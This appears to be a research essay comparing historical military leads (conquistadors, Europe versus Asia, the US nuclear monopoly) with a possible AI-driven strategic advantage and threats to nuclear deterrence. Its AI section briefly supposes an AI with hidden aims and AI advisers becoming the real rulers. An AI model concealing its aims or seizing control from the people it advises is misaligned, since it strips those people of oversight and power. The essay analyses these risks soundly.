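Sharman's *Myths of military revolution* rejects Parker's claim that the military revolution explains the rise of the West. It argues that the features that defined the revolution in Europe were absent from European expeditions overseas. Cortés and Pizarro led small, mostly private ventures, not huge permanent armies paid for by a tax-collecting state.

Sharman attributes European success in the Americas mainly to native allies and disease. In Asia and Africa, he argues, Europeans survived mainly by deferring to powerful local rulers. The New York Journal of Books review of his book, *Empires of the Weak*, quotes his judgement that Europeans knew they "stood little chance of mastering foes" with far larger forces. They therefore traded on terms those rulers would accept. A Sri Lankan king said of the division of power in the sixteenth century that the Christians could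 be lords of the sea while he was lord of the land.

Sharman also points to the Ottoman Empire. According to a Times Higher Education review of his *Empires of the Weak*, European states sent large professional armies against a non-European enemy only in eastern Europe and North Africa, where they fought the Ottomans and lost more often than they won. This is good evidence that the new methods did not guarantee victory, but it doesn't show that they were useless, because the Ottomans had excellent artillery and infantry of their own.

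De Jesus agrees with much of this but thinks Sharman goes too far in saying that Europeans fought almost entirely differently overseas. Albuquerque's drilled pikemen and gunners followed European practice, and the Portuguese added a bastioned front to their fortress at Diu in 1546–47. Still, de Jesus endorses Sharman's description of Portuguese success as "capturing and defending coastal strong points in an environment of political fragmentation".

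The sea is the hardest case for Sharman's argument, since he accepts that European ships consistently beat much larger Asian fleets. He writes that Europeans won control of the sea "largely by default", because the rulers of the great Asian states drew their wealth from land and took little interest in ocean trade. The Portuguese did have a real lead, but it lasted partly because the states most able to challenge it saw little reason to.

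Sharman's evidence damages Parker's thesis more than it damages Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo never claimed that gunpowder explained the conquests, and he too treats allies as essential. He and Sharman differ over how much the Europeans' own abilities mattered. Asia is the better test, because disease and a huge technological gap were missing there. The Portuguese gained a profitable chain of ports, which is a lot for a thousand men, but they did not take over any of the large states inland.

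### What carries over to AI

On either account, the invaders gained most from divisions among their opponents. The rivals of a leading AI power could in principle combine against it, but Tlaxcala's choice shows that they might not. A country that hated its neighbour might prefer to side with the leading power. Kokotajlo imagines a similar scenario with an AI system in place of the Spaniards, in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them and the advisers end up as the real rulers.

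Surprise is also relevant to AI, although it tends to work only once. Atahualpa walked into Pizarro's ambush because he did not expect a small band of strangers to attack an emperor in front of his army. Manco Inca knew the Spaniards well by the time he rebelled, and he destroyed several of their columns. A new kind of cyberattack might also succeed the first time, especially if it removed an enemy's leaders or stopped their orders from getting through.

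The victims also misunderstood what the newcomers wanted. This seems a closer parallel to an AI with hidden aims than to a contest between countries, since the United States and China know far more about each other than Atahualpa knew about Spain. The Tlaxcaltecs could watch the Spaniards fight, but they could not know what Spanish rule would be like in fifty years. People who hand decisions to a capable AI could likewise misjudge its aims.

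Other parts of these cases apply poorly to AI. An AI power could not count on an epidemic that killed its enemies and spared its own people, unless someone engineered one. It also could not expect strong states to ignore AI the way the Asian empires ignored the ocean. Most importantly, the gap between Europeans and the peoples of the Americas had built up over thousands of years of separation, whereas leading AI developers are months apart and use similar methods.

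In their comparison with the conquistadors, Hendrycks and his co-authors assume that AI could open a gap that large before rivals copied it. Without an intelligence explosion, two countries a few months apart in AI development would be more like Portugal and Gujarat, which both had cannon and would not fight on each other's ground.

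## Europe and Asia: from rough parity to industrial superiority

Chinese alchemists invented gunpowder around 800, and Chinese armies had true guns by the middle of the thirteenth century, decades before guns reached western Europe in the 1320s. But by 1914, Europeans had beaten China in several wars and held colonies on every inhabited continent besides their own. The large states of Asia had guns early and shared Europe's immunity to smallpox, so neither disease nor thousands of years of isolation can explain why they fell behind.

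In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), the economic historian Philip Hoffman argues that Europe's lead built up over centuries of competition between its rulers. The historian Tonio Andrade thinks China kept up with Europe in most respects until the eighteenth century and then fell behind within about eighty years. If Andrade is right, a great power can lose its position much faster than Hoffman's account suggests.

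### Hoffman's tournament

Hoffman models war as a tournament between two rulers for a prize worth *P*, which might be territory, trade or glory. A ruler who wants to compete first pays a fixed cost *b* for things like dockyards and tax offices. He then decides how many units of military resources, *z*, to put into the war, at a cost of *c* per unit. This cost is partly political, because it is high where nobles or towns resist taxes. If both rulers fight, the first can expect to gain

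P × z₁/(z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁ − b

The fraction is his chance of winning. It has the same form as Gennaioli and Voth's formula with λ equal to 1, except that here the rulers choose how much to commit. If only one ruler prepares for war, he takes the prize without a fight.

If each ruler responds optimally to the other, together they commit P/(c₁ + c₂) units, where P is the value of the prize and c₁ and c₂ are their costs per unit. The first ruler wins with probability c₂/(c₁ + c₂). If the second ruler has the higher cost per unit, he will fight only if P is at least b(1 + c₂/c₁)², where b is the fixed cost of fighting. For example, if the prize is worth 100 and the fixed cost is 10, he will fight only if his cost per unit is no more than about 2.16 times the first ruler's.

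| Cost per unit (ruler 1, ruler 2) | Units committed if both fight | Ruler 1's chance of winning | Ruler 2's expected gain from fighting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 50 | 50% | 15 | War |
| 2, 2 | 25 | 50% | 15 | War |
| 1, 3 | 25 | 75% | −3.75 | Ruler 2 stays out |

Rulers learn by fighting. Each unit of resources they spend on war gives them a chance of finding a better weapon or tactic, which both sides can use in later wars. If that chance were 2 per cent, the rulers in the first row would have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one improvement, and those in the second row a 40 per cent chance. Both pairs fight equally often, but the second pair learns more slowly because its wars are smaller. The rulers in the third row don't fight, so they learn nothing.

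Frequent war is therefore only one of the model's conditions. Rulers must also spend heavily on war, so they must be able to raise taxes without much political resistance. They must spend the money on guns rather than older weapons such as mounted archers, and they must be able to copy improvements quickly, including from their enemies. Hoffman argues that only western Europe met all these conditions for centuries.

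### The evidence from prices

If rulers were learning how to make better use of gunpowder, weapons should have become cheaper to produce. *Why Is It That Europeans Ended Up Conquering the Rest of the Globe?* (Hoffman 2006) compares the prices of English and French guns with the cost of the labour and materials used to make them. In nearly every series, productivity grew by more than 0.5 per cent a year, and for late medieval English artillery it grew by 0.9 per cent. In most other industries before 1800, it grew by no more than 0.1 per cent. After two centuries of growth at 0.5 per cent a year, the same inputs would produce 2.7 times as many guns, compared with about 1.2 times as many at 0.1 per cent.

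These estimates depend on the first and last prices in each series, so Hoffman checked them by comparing weapon prices with the prices of spades and nails, which craftsmen made in similar ways. The results are good evidence that European gunmaking improved steadily, but not that it improved faster than Asian gunmaking, because he had no comparable Asian series.

### Japan and the Ottoman Empire

Japan fits the model well. During the civil wars that began in 1467, its warlords improved the arquebus, an early type of musket, and invented volley fire independently of the Dutch. The Tokugawa family then unified the country. With no rival left to fight, Japan stopped developing new weapons during the seventeenth century.

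The Ottoman record is more mixed. After the naval battle of Lepanto in 1571, Venetian gunfounders judged the captured Ottoman cannon not worth reusing. They melted the guns down and had to add new metal because the original metal was so poor. Hoffman considers this strong evidence of a gap in quality, since people at the time reused almost everything, even dead soldiers' clothes. But it is one judgement about one batch of guns, and Hoffman accepts that the Ottomans also made excellent artillery in the sixteenth century.

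He also points out that the Ottomans and other Asian rulers hired European gunmakers and officers. So did Florence and Venice when they copied the French guns in the 1490s. Hiring foreigners shows that a state is behind in some skill, but it is also one of the quickest ways to catch up. A more lasting Ottoman weakness was low tax revenue, which in Hoffman's terms meant a high cost per unit.

### The siege of Zeelandia

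Chinese and European forces rarely fought each other before the nineteenth century. Their most important war began in 1661, when Koxinga, a Chinese warlord loyal to the fallen Ming dynasty, invaded the Dutch colony on Taiwan. He landed about 25,000 men against little more than a thousand Dutch soldiers. *An Accelerating Divergence?* (Andrade 2011) concludes from Dutch and Chinese sources that the Dutch might have won, though Andrade had once thought they never had a chance.

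They did not owe this to their muskets. Koxinga's men routed Dutch musketeers in both open battles, even though most of his men carried bows or long slashing blades and the Dutch had taught volley fire to the rest of Europe. Koxinga had drilled his troops himself and punished officers for the smallest mistakes. His cannon were as good as the Dutch ones, and his gunners were at least as skilled.

The Dutch held out because they had a bastioned fortress, Zeelandia Castle. Koxinga had captured much thicker walls in China, but those walls lacked bastions, which let defenders fire along the wall at attackers from the side. He placed his guns as if he were attacking a Chinese city, and the crossfire slaughtered his men. In deep water, one Dutch ship could also fight ten or more war junks. A Dutch warship carried thirty or more cannon, while a typical junk carried eight to ten.

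The Dutch ships could also sail closer to the wind. Koxinga had timed his invasion so that the monsoon would stop the Dutch from sending to Java for help, but a small, fast ship got through against the wind, and a relief fleet arrived that summer. Its commanders could have tried to cut off Koxinga's rice, but they attacked in shallow water and lost badly. Hunger and disease may have killed half his army before a German deserter helped him design better siege works. The Dutch surrendered on 1 February 1662, nine months after the siege began. The treaty gave Koxinga the castle with its artillery, goods and money (USC US-China Institute, *Treaty between Koxinga and the Dutch Government 1662*).

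*Age of Gunpowder*, a review of Andrade's later book, objects that the battles he relies on were only skirmishes. Two small battles can't establish that Chinese and European armies were equal, and Andrade himself warns against reading too much into them. Koxinga also greatly outnumbered the Dutch. But the siege lasted long enough to show that the Dutch lead in ships and fortresses was real, as the Portuguese lead at sea had been in the Indian Ocean.

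### Was China behind?

Andrade (2016), in *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, disputes several parts of Hoffman's account of China. Hoffman holds that China had little use for guns because its main enemies were mounted nomads. Andrade accepted a similar view in 2011 but now cites many campaigns in which Chinese armies used guns successfully against nomads, including some with short, quick-firing guns designed for the purpose. Southern China also had many enemies who fought on foot. In 1560 the Chinese general Qi Jiguang described musketeers firing by ranks, more than thirty years before Willem Lodewijk's letter.

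Hoffman also argues that new weapons spread more slowly in a large empire. But Chinese officials who captured Portuguese guns in the south in 1522 sent them 1,500 miles to Beijing, where workshops were making copies the next year. Hoffman's claim that guns cost more in China depends on two prices from a single northern source, written when guns were scarce.

The Chinese lacked heavy siege guns. Andrade attributes this to their city walls, which had earth cores and were about ten times as thick as European ones, so early cannon could do little against them. Europeans developed big guns, he argues, because their own walls were thin enough to make the effort worthwhile. If he is right, differences in weapons can reflect different targets as much as different abilities.

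Andrade thinks innovation in China rose and fell with the amount of fighting. China led the world until about 1450, fell behind during a quieter period, then caught up by the 1530s and kept pace with Europe until the 1680s, except in ships and fortresses. The Qing dynasty then defeated its last serious rivals, and from about 1760 to 1839 China fought fewer wars than in any other period of its imperial history. Its army decayed while Europe fought the Seven Years' War and the Napoleonic Wars.

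Hoffman's model can explain the Qing peace, since a ruler too strong to challenge has no reason to improve his weapons. Andrade replies that the amount of war explains the lack of improvement just as well, without the extra conditions about taxes, nomads and distance. Eighteenth-century India could help settle the matter, because its states fought constantly. Hoffman believes they produced few military innovations of their own, which would show that war alone is not enough to produce innovation. Andrade thinks they innovated rapidly, but he cites the evidence only in general terms.

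Andrade has the better evidence on the timing of China's decline. Whenever the decline began, the Qing had achieved something close to a decisive advantage within their own region, and the resulting security left them unprepared for an enemy from outside the region.

### The Opium War and Omdurman

The usual estimates are that Europeans controlled 35 per cent of the world's land in 1800 and 84 per cent in 1914. Both figures include Europe itself and former colonies such as the United States. Hoffman tried to reproduce the 1800 figure and got between 36 and 51 per cent, depending on how much of the land claimed by Europeans he counted as under their control. Andrade adds that most of the land taken before 1800 was in the Americas, where disease had helped the invaders. Large conquests in Africa and mainland Asia came mostly in the nineteenth century, when Europeans had a much bigger technological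 lead. That lead is the nearest precedent for the one that some writers expect AI to provide.

The table gives approximate figures for two famous European victories and one defeat.

| Conflict | European-led force | Opposing force | European-led dead in battle | Opposing dead in battle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opium War, 1839–42 | Nearly 20,000 soldiers and sailors by 1842 | 800,000 on paper, a few thousand in most battles | Under 100 | Several thousand |
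| Adwa, 1896 | 18,000 | 100,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 to 7,000 |
| Omdurman, 1898 | 26,000 | 50,000 | About 50 | 11,000 |

Britain went to war with China after Qing officials destroyed British merchants' opium. Andrade describes Chinese forces using seventeenth-century cannon against nineteenth-century British arms. Steam mattered at least as much as firepower. The iron steamer *Nemesis* could enter shallow rivers and tow sailing warships against the current, so the British could use their naval advantage inland, which the Portuguese and Dutch had never been able to do. In July 1842 they captured Zhenjiang, where the canal that carried grain to Beijing crossed the Yangtze. The emperor made peace the next month.

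Britain gained Hong Kong, trading rights in five ports and a large payment in silver, but it did not try to govern China. The defeat did not lead to thorough reform. *Gunpowder Age*, Bookish.Asia's review of Andrade's book, quotes his view that the war was "not in itself significant enough to shock the Qing" into such reform. The dynasty survived until 1912.

At Omdurman in Sudan, an army under the British general Herbert Kitchener faced the Mahdists, who had set up an Islamic state in the 1880s. The Mahdists charged across open ground against artillery, magazine rifles and Maxim machine guns, and lost more than 200 men for each man they killed. Most of Kitchener's soldiers were Egyptian or Sudanese, so here too an imperial power relied heavily on local troops.

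Modern weapons had not been enough fifteen years earlier. In 1883 the Mahdists destroyed an Egyptian army of about 10,000 men under a British officer, William Hicks, although it had modern rifles, artillery and machine guns. The army had marched far into dry country, where it was short of water and cut off from supplies. Kitchener built a railway across the desert and brought gunboats up the Nile before he fought. Britain could pay for this and wait two years for the result.

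### Adwa, Japan and the rivals in Europe

Ethiopia had little arms industry, but Emperor Menelik II bought or received large numbers of modern rifles from Europe, including many from Italy. When Italy tried to make the country a protectorate, he raised an army of about 100,000. At Adwa on 1 March 1896, the Italian columns lost contact with one another in the mountains, and he defeated them separately. Italy recognized Ethiopia's independence that year.

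Imported rifles protected Ethiopia from Italian conquest for about forty years. Italy invaded again in 1935 with aircraft, tanks and poison gas, and this time it won, though it held the country only until 1941. A state that buys its weapons can catch up quickly, but it has to buy again whenever the technology changes, and its suppliers may refuse to sell.

Japan went much further. It was about as far behind as China when American warships forced it to open its ports in 1854. It defeated China in 1894–95 and Russia in 1904–05. Its main battleships in the Russian war came from British yards, but by then it also had conscription, modern schools and growing industries of its own. Japan had caught up with at least one European great power in about fifty years, despite more than two centuries of peace before 1854. Andrade blames China's slower response on political structures that blocked reform,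 not on any deep backwardness.

Because the European powers were rivals, a country that could not get weapons or advisers from one could often get them from another. Rivalry also protected the Europeans from one another. Two weeks after Omdurman, Kitchener reached Fashoda on the upper Nile and found a French expedition of fewer than 150 men. He could easily have destroyed it, but he negotiated because an attack could have meant war with France. The French government withdrew the expedition after weeks of diplomacy and British naval preparations.

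The empires did not last, because the world wars weakened the countries that ruled them. India became independent in 1947 and most of Africa by the late 1960s, although Europe was still far richer than its colonies and had better weapons than ever. France kept more than 400,000 troops in Algeria and largely suppressed the rebels in the field, but it left in 1962 because it could not make its rule acceptable to Algerians without sacrifices French voters were unwilling to make. Control lasted longest where settlers had become the majority, as in Australia and Siberia.

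### Growth or guns?

Industrial growth explains the European conquests of the nineteenth century better than any single invention does. The conquests shared a flow of new equipment, along with the railways, steamships and money to use it far from home. No one weapon was common to them all. Machine guns help to explain Omdurman, but Britain won the Opium War two decades before anyone used one in battle.

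Hoffman warns against crediting industry alone, since Europeans had armed ships on every ocean before the industrial revolution spread beyond Britain. In an article for *Time*, he argues that industrialization made an existing lead more overwhelming by adding useful knowledge to what rulers had learned from war. The Montreal Review's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World* summarizes the next step in his account, in which research kept weapons improving even when the European powers were at peace, so they no longer had to learn by fighting.

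Military spending may also have helped cause industrial growth, as Hoffman suggests. *Why Did Europe Conquer the World*, a review on the economic history site EH.Net, finds this harder to verify, because spending on war left less money to invest elsewhere. Either way, weapons and industry drew on many of the same skills, such as boring metal accurately, so historians can't neatly separate their effects.

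The size of an economy was a poor guide to its military power. China probably had the largest economy in the world in 1839, and the economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that it had produced about a third of the world's manufactured goods in 1800. But hand spinners, weavers and potters made most of those goods, and the government collected little tax. So even if one country used AI to outgrow the rest, as Davidson argues it could, it would still have to turn its large share of world output into usable military force.

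Modest differences in growth could have large military effects. If output per person grows by 1.5 per cent a year in one country and not at all in another, the first is only 2.1 times as productive after fifty years and 4.4 times after a century. Yet Kitchener's army killed more than 200 men for each one it lost. Growth brought new kinds of equipment as well as more of the old kinds, and an army without the new kinds could hardly fight back in open battle. If AI raised growth rates far above those of the nineteenth century, a similar military gap might open in years instead of generations.

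But the gap at Omdurman was between an industrial power and a state with almost no industry. Britain's lead over other industrializing countries was much smaller and did not last. Although Britain industrialized several decades before any other country, the United States and Germany both produced more manufactured goods by 1914. British engineers, machinery and capital had helped them catch up. At its height Britain ruled about a quarter of the world's land, but it could not dictate to any of its main industrial rivals.

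## The American nuclear monopoly, and whether AI could end nuclear deterrence

From July 1945 to August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. It also had by far the world's largest economy, and the war had left its factories untouched. If a technological lead could let one country dominate all the others, the United States probably had the best chance of any country so far. Yet in those four years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin and built its own atomic bomb.

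### How many bombs there were

The monopoly was much weaker than it looked. The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* lists only 13 bombs for 1947. Gartner's series in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* is higher throughout.

| Year | Bombs (official count) | Bombs (Gartner) | Total explosive power, official (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0.26 |
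| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 9.53 |

The two series may differ partly because they count on different dates. Norris, Cochran and Arkin's *History of the Nuclear Stockpile* also gives 13 bombs for 1947, but as of the end of June. On either count, the arsenal was tiny by later standards. By 1960, American nuclear weapons had a combined explosive power of about 20,000 megatons, nearly 5,000 times the official figure for 1949.

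Production was slow because materials were scarce and workers made many parts by hand. Acceptable castings for the explosive that set off the bomb became available only in April 1947. The Mark III, which entered service that month, was too big and heavy, took a long time to assemble and had a weak tail. The first mass-produced bomb, the Mark IV, went into production in March 1949, five months before the monopoly ended.

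The bombs also had to reach their targets. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes the first American plan for a war with the Soviet Union, which relied on bomber bases in Britain, Egypt and India. American studies predicted that the Soviet army would overrun much of western Europe. The Soviet Union could therefore respond to an atomic attack without any new technology, by occupying the countries the United States most wanted to protect.

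In May 1949 a committee under the Air Force general Hubert Harmon estimated the effects of an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities. It expected the bombs to destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry. It did not expect them to break the Soviet people's will to fight, and thought they might strengthen it.

Hardly anyone knew the size of the stockpile. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that governed atomic energy, asked in a 1949 speech whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs". The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes his complaint that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others could answer. The secrecy hid American weakness from the Soviet Union, but it also made the monopoly's value hard for most American politicians to judge.

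### How the monopoly ended

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. It was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb, which Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on it at Los Alamos, had described in detail to Soviet intelligence in 1945. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Copying the bomb still took much longer than the six months or so that Florence had needed to copy French cannon, because the Soviet Union had to find uranium and build reactors to make the plutonium.

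American estimates of how long the Soviet Union would take to build an atomic bomb varied widely. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, thought it might take up to twenty years. Lieutenant General Albert Wedemeyer warned in January 1947 that the Soviets would have atomic weapons within a few years. In the summer of 1949, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date.

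### The Berlin blockade

The monopoly faced its hardest test in June 1948, when the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain. The same type of aircraft had bombed Hiroshima, but these could not carry atomic bombs. American and British transport planes supplied the city until Stalin ended the blockade in May 1949.

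Many American officials concluded that the atomic threat had worked. It may have helped discourage Soviet forces from shooting down the planes supplying Berlin, though Stalin had other reasons to avoid a war. The bomb did not stop him from starting the blockade, and the airlift did more than the threat to defeat it.

### Arguments for preventive war

Some American officers thought the coming end of the monopoly justified a preventive war, one that a country starts because it expects to be in a worse position later. General Orvil Anderson, who headed the Air War College, argued that no defence against bombers was reliable, so the only way to stop an atomic attack was to destroy the enemy's air force before it took off. He wanted to treat building such a force as an act of war. A board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini came close to agreeing when it recommended that the United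 States redefine aggression so that it could strike before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff put the idea to Truman.

The main argument against preventive war was moral and political, because most Americans believed their country should not strike first. There was also a practical objection, since the Harmon committee's estimates suggested that an attack would start a long war instead of ending one quickly. Truman later wrote that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." When Anderson recommended preventive war in a 1950 interview, the Air Force removed him from his post.

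Gentile warns against trusting Truman's memoirs too far. Truman described these years in terms of deterrence, an idea that came to dominate policy only after 1950. Planners during these years were preparing to win a war. But plans for winning a war are not evidence that a government wants to start one, and no American government adopted preventive war as policy.

The United States also sought an agreement to keep the bomb from spreading. In 1946 it offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled all dangerous atomic work. The Soviet Union refused because it would have had to accept inspections and stop its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. The United States did not use force to impose the plan.

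### Unable or unwilling?

Until about 1948, the United States lacked the means to defeat the Soviet Union, and that is enough to explain its restraint. Nine or thirteen bombs could not have defeated a country that had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and kept fighting. Even in 1949, American planners did not expect bombing alone to bring victory, and conquering the Soviet Union would have required an enormous army.

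But the United States lacked the means to dominate partly by choice. It cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to 1.5 million in the two years after the war. A government set on domination would have kept more of them and given bomb production a higher priority. By June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft that could deliver them, while Soviet bombers could reach America only on one-way flights. It still did not attack. Unwillingness therefore explains more of its restraint in 1950 than in the first years after the war.

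In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace suggested that American leaders did not launch a first strike because they doubted the public would tolerate one and did not want to look like aggressors. These reasons depend on the country and its leaders, so a different government with the same bombs might have acted differently.

The United States also lost its monopoly just as it was learning to mass-produce the bomb. If the monopoly had lasted until 1953, as the CIA expected, the country would have had more than 800 bombs, about five times as many as in 1949. A country could waste a lead in AI in the same way if rivals caught up before it could turn that lead into usable forces.

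### Second-strike capability

Today a leader in AI would face rivals that already have nuclear weapons. The hardest obstacle to dominating them is their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. A country that has it can destroy an attacker's cities even after losing most of its own forces.

Countries protect their nuclear weapons in different ways. The United States has missiles in hardened silos, bombers that can disperse in a crisis, and submarines that hide in the ocean. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places.

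James Fearon, in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), uses North Korea to show how much nuclear weapons can protect a weak country. North Korea's population is 7 per cent of America's, and its economy is minuscule by comparison. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now nobody can safely invade North Korea. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the bigger and stronger side usually wins. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more may win even if it is much weaker.

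If he is right, outgrowing the rest of the world would not be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. A country could produce 90 per cent of the world's output and still be unable to force a nuclear-armed rival to give up its territory or its government.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the choice facing an attacker in a formula. Let π be the chance that a first strike prevents all retaliation, D the damage that retaliation would do, and I the cost of the attack itself. The attack is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

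(I + (1 − π)D)/π

Suppose an attacker would lose 1,000 units from retaliation if the attack failed, and 10 from the attack itself whether or not it succeeded. With a 50 per cent chance of success, success would have to gain the attacker more than 1,020 to justify the attack. At 90 per cent the threshold falls to about 122, and at 99 per cent to about 20. AI could therefore make an attack far more tempting without making success certain, provided leaders believed the estimate of their chances.

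The same paper argues that a race to AGI has no equivalent of the second strike, because the winner would dominate the loser in every domain. But this assumes that AGI would end nuclear deterrence, which is the point in dispute. If the loser still has nuclear weapons that can survive an attack, it can retaliate even against an opponent with AGI.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

AI could threaten second-strike capability by helping an attacker find and destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons, stop those that survive, or disrupt the systems that control them.

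Submarines are hard to find because the ocean is vast and noisy and seawater blocks radar. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from many kinds of sensors and directing large numbers of underwater drones. It could also search satellite images for missile trucks much faster than human analysts can. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who gave the 80,000 Hours interview alongside Winter-Levy, pointed out that the side hiding its weapons has cheap countermeasures, such as decoys and netting over roads. Russia and China can also keep their submarines near home, where they are easier to protect.

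The US Navy's tracking of Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s is a partial precedent. The Navy was often good at tracking them, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. But it was never good enough for the United States to count on destroying the whole Soviet deterrent.

An attacker has to find almost all of a country's nuclear weapons at once, because a single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose the country has 12 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only about a one in three chance of destroying them all. At 99.9 per cent for each target, that rises to nearly nine in ten. The chances would not be independent in practice, since one breakthrough might expose every submarine and one unnoticed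 flaw might save many of them.

### Missile defence

A missile defence would have to track perhaps hundreds of warheads moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, tell them apart from decoys and hit them in less than half an hour. AI could help with each task, but attackers can usually add decoys more cheaply than defenders can add interceptors. Winter-Levy cited American discussion of a system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over twenty years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

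Even a perfect missile defence might not end nuclear deterrence, because countries can deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Russia is developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, partly in response to American missile defences.

### Command systems

An attacker could also try to block the order to retaliate. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026) describes an attack that would destroy most American nuclear forces as extremely difficult to imagine, and describes a greater concern, an attack that would kill the president and other leaders before they could respond. The United States prepares for this with airborne command posts and procedures for ordering a launch quickly.

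Cyberattack is the most uncertain part of the problem. AI has become very good at finding flaws in software, and outsiders cannot know how many remain in secret military networks. But nuclear powers keep important systems off the internet and have several separate ways to send orders. An attacker also can't test its methods on the real network without risking discovery, and a discovered intrusion could look like the start of a nuclear war.

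Some countries have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions to follow if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to help ensure retaliation if its leadership was killed, though accounts differ on how automatic it was.

### Fearon's case for continued deterrence

Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to overcome these defences, even if it is far more capable than people. A disarming strike would involve thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. AI could simulate the attack, but the simulation would depend on guesses about what the enemy had hidden. Even a superintelligence can't predict a choice that a general makes at random, such as by tossing a coin in private.

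Fearon's second argument is that the threatened country would respond. If its submarines became easier to find, it could build more decoys, add mobile launchers or develop other ways of delivering its weapons. Many of these measures would not require AI as good as the attacker's. Fearon accepts that the measures could be costly and dangerous, and that an arms race might follow. He also makes an exception for an AI that could control people's minds, but thinks nuclear strategy would then be a minor worry.

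Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, goes further and doubts that even a new nuclear monopoly would bring control. Nuclear powers have often failed to get their way against countries without nuclear weapons, as the United States did in Vietnam and Afghanistan. This is a good argument against easy domination, but the United States fought both wars without using its nuclear weapons, and the argument is weaker if the stronger side is willing to use them.

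### Replies to Fearon

Some strategists do not think a first strike would have to be perfect. If an attack destroyed 90 per cent of an enemy's 300 warheads and missile defences stopped 80 per cent of the rest, six would get through. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, think the difference between losing two cities and losing twenty matters a great deal. Most academic specialists reply that the prospect of losing even a few would deter any sensible leader. More AI will not settle this, because the two sides disagree about how much loss a government would accept.

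A stronger reply is that AI might improve faster than nuclear forces could adapt. Winter-Levy, who broadly shares Fearon's view, accepts that this could open a dangerous window. The threatened country might not notice the danger. It could see a rival filling the ocean with sensors, but it might not see that the rival's computers had become much better at interpreting data they already had. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) illustrates how slowly nuclear forces change with the first Columbia-class submarine, which the United States began building in 2020 and plans to finish in 2031. A country could deploy decoys and netting much faster, but only if it knew it needed them.

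Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that disarming strikes have been unaffordable rather than physically impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, an attacker can add missiles for less than the defender spends to stop them. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold for the leading country by automating engineering and paperwork. A rival without such AI might then go bankrupt trying to keep up.

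His numbers don't quite support this. A tenfold cut would lower the interceptor's price to $1 million, the same as the missile's, but in his example of a winning defence interceptors cost $100,000, which requires a hundredfold cut. He uses the accounts of two rocket companies, where research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that for free, costs would fall only two- or threefold. The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing and purchased parts. Some parts could become much cheaper, as he points out, but research is a smaller share of the cost when a factory makes tens of thousands of interceptors, so automating it would save proportionally less.

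Pimpale is still right that Fearon shows countermeasures exist but doesn't show that a much poorer country could afford enough of them for decades. North Korea can deter its enemies today because they have no cheap way to find and intercept all its missiles.

Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They suggest that people wondering whether a superintelligence could disarm them might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a good reason to avoid certainty, but not a reason to think that a particular defence would fail. Fearon has the better argument if AI improves gradually, because the defender needs only a few of its weapons to survive and has time to protect them. His argument is much weaker if one country secretly gains a very large lead in a year or two.

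### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose a different kind of deterrence, which they call "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on the training of new models, then attack power supplies or bomb data centres. Because every country would expect this, none would make the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this already describes the situation of the great powers, and suggest making it more stable by agreeing on what would provoke an attack and building data centres far from cities.

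A country with a second-strike capability can wait until it has been attacked, but one that relies on sabotage for deterrence has to act before its rival succeeds. It therefore has to know when the rival is getting close, which may be very difficult. Even METR's staff, who worked inside Anthropic with its cooperation, could only roughly estimate how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less, so it might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

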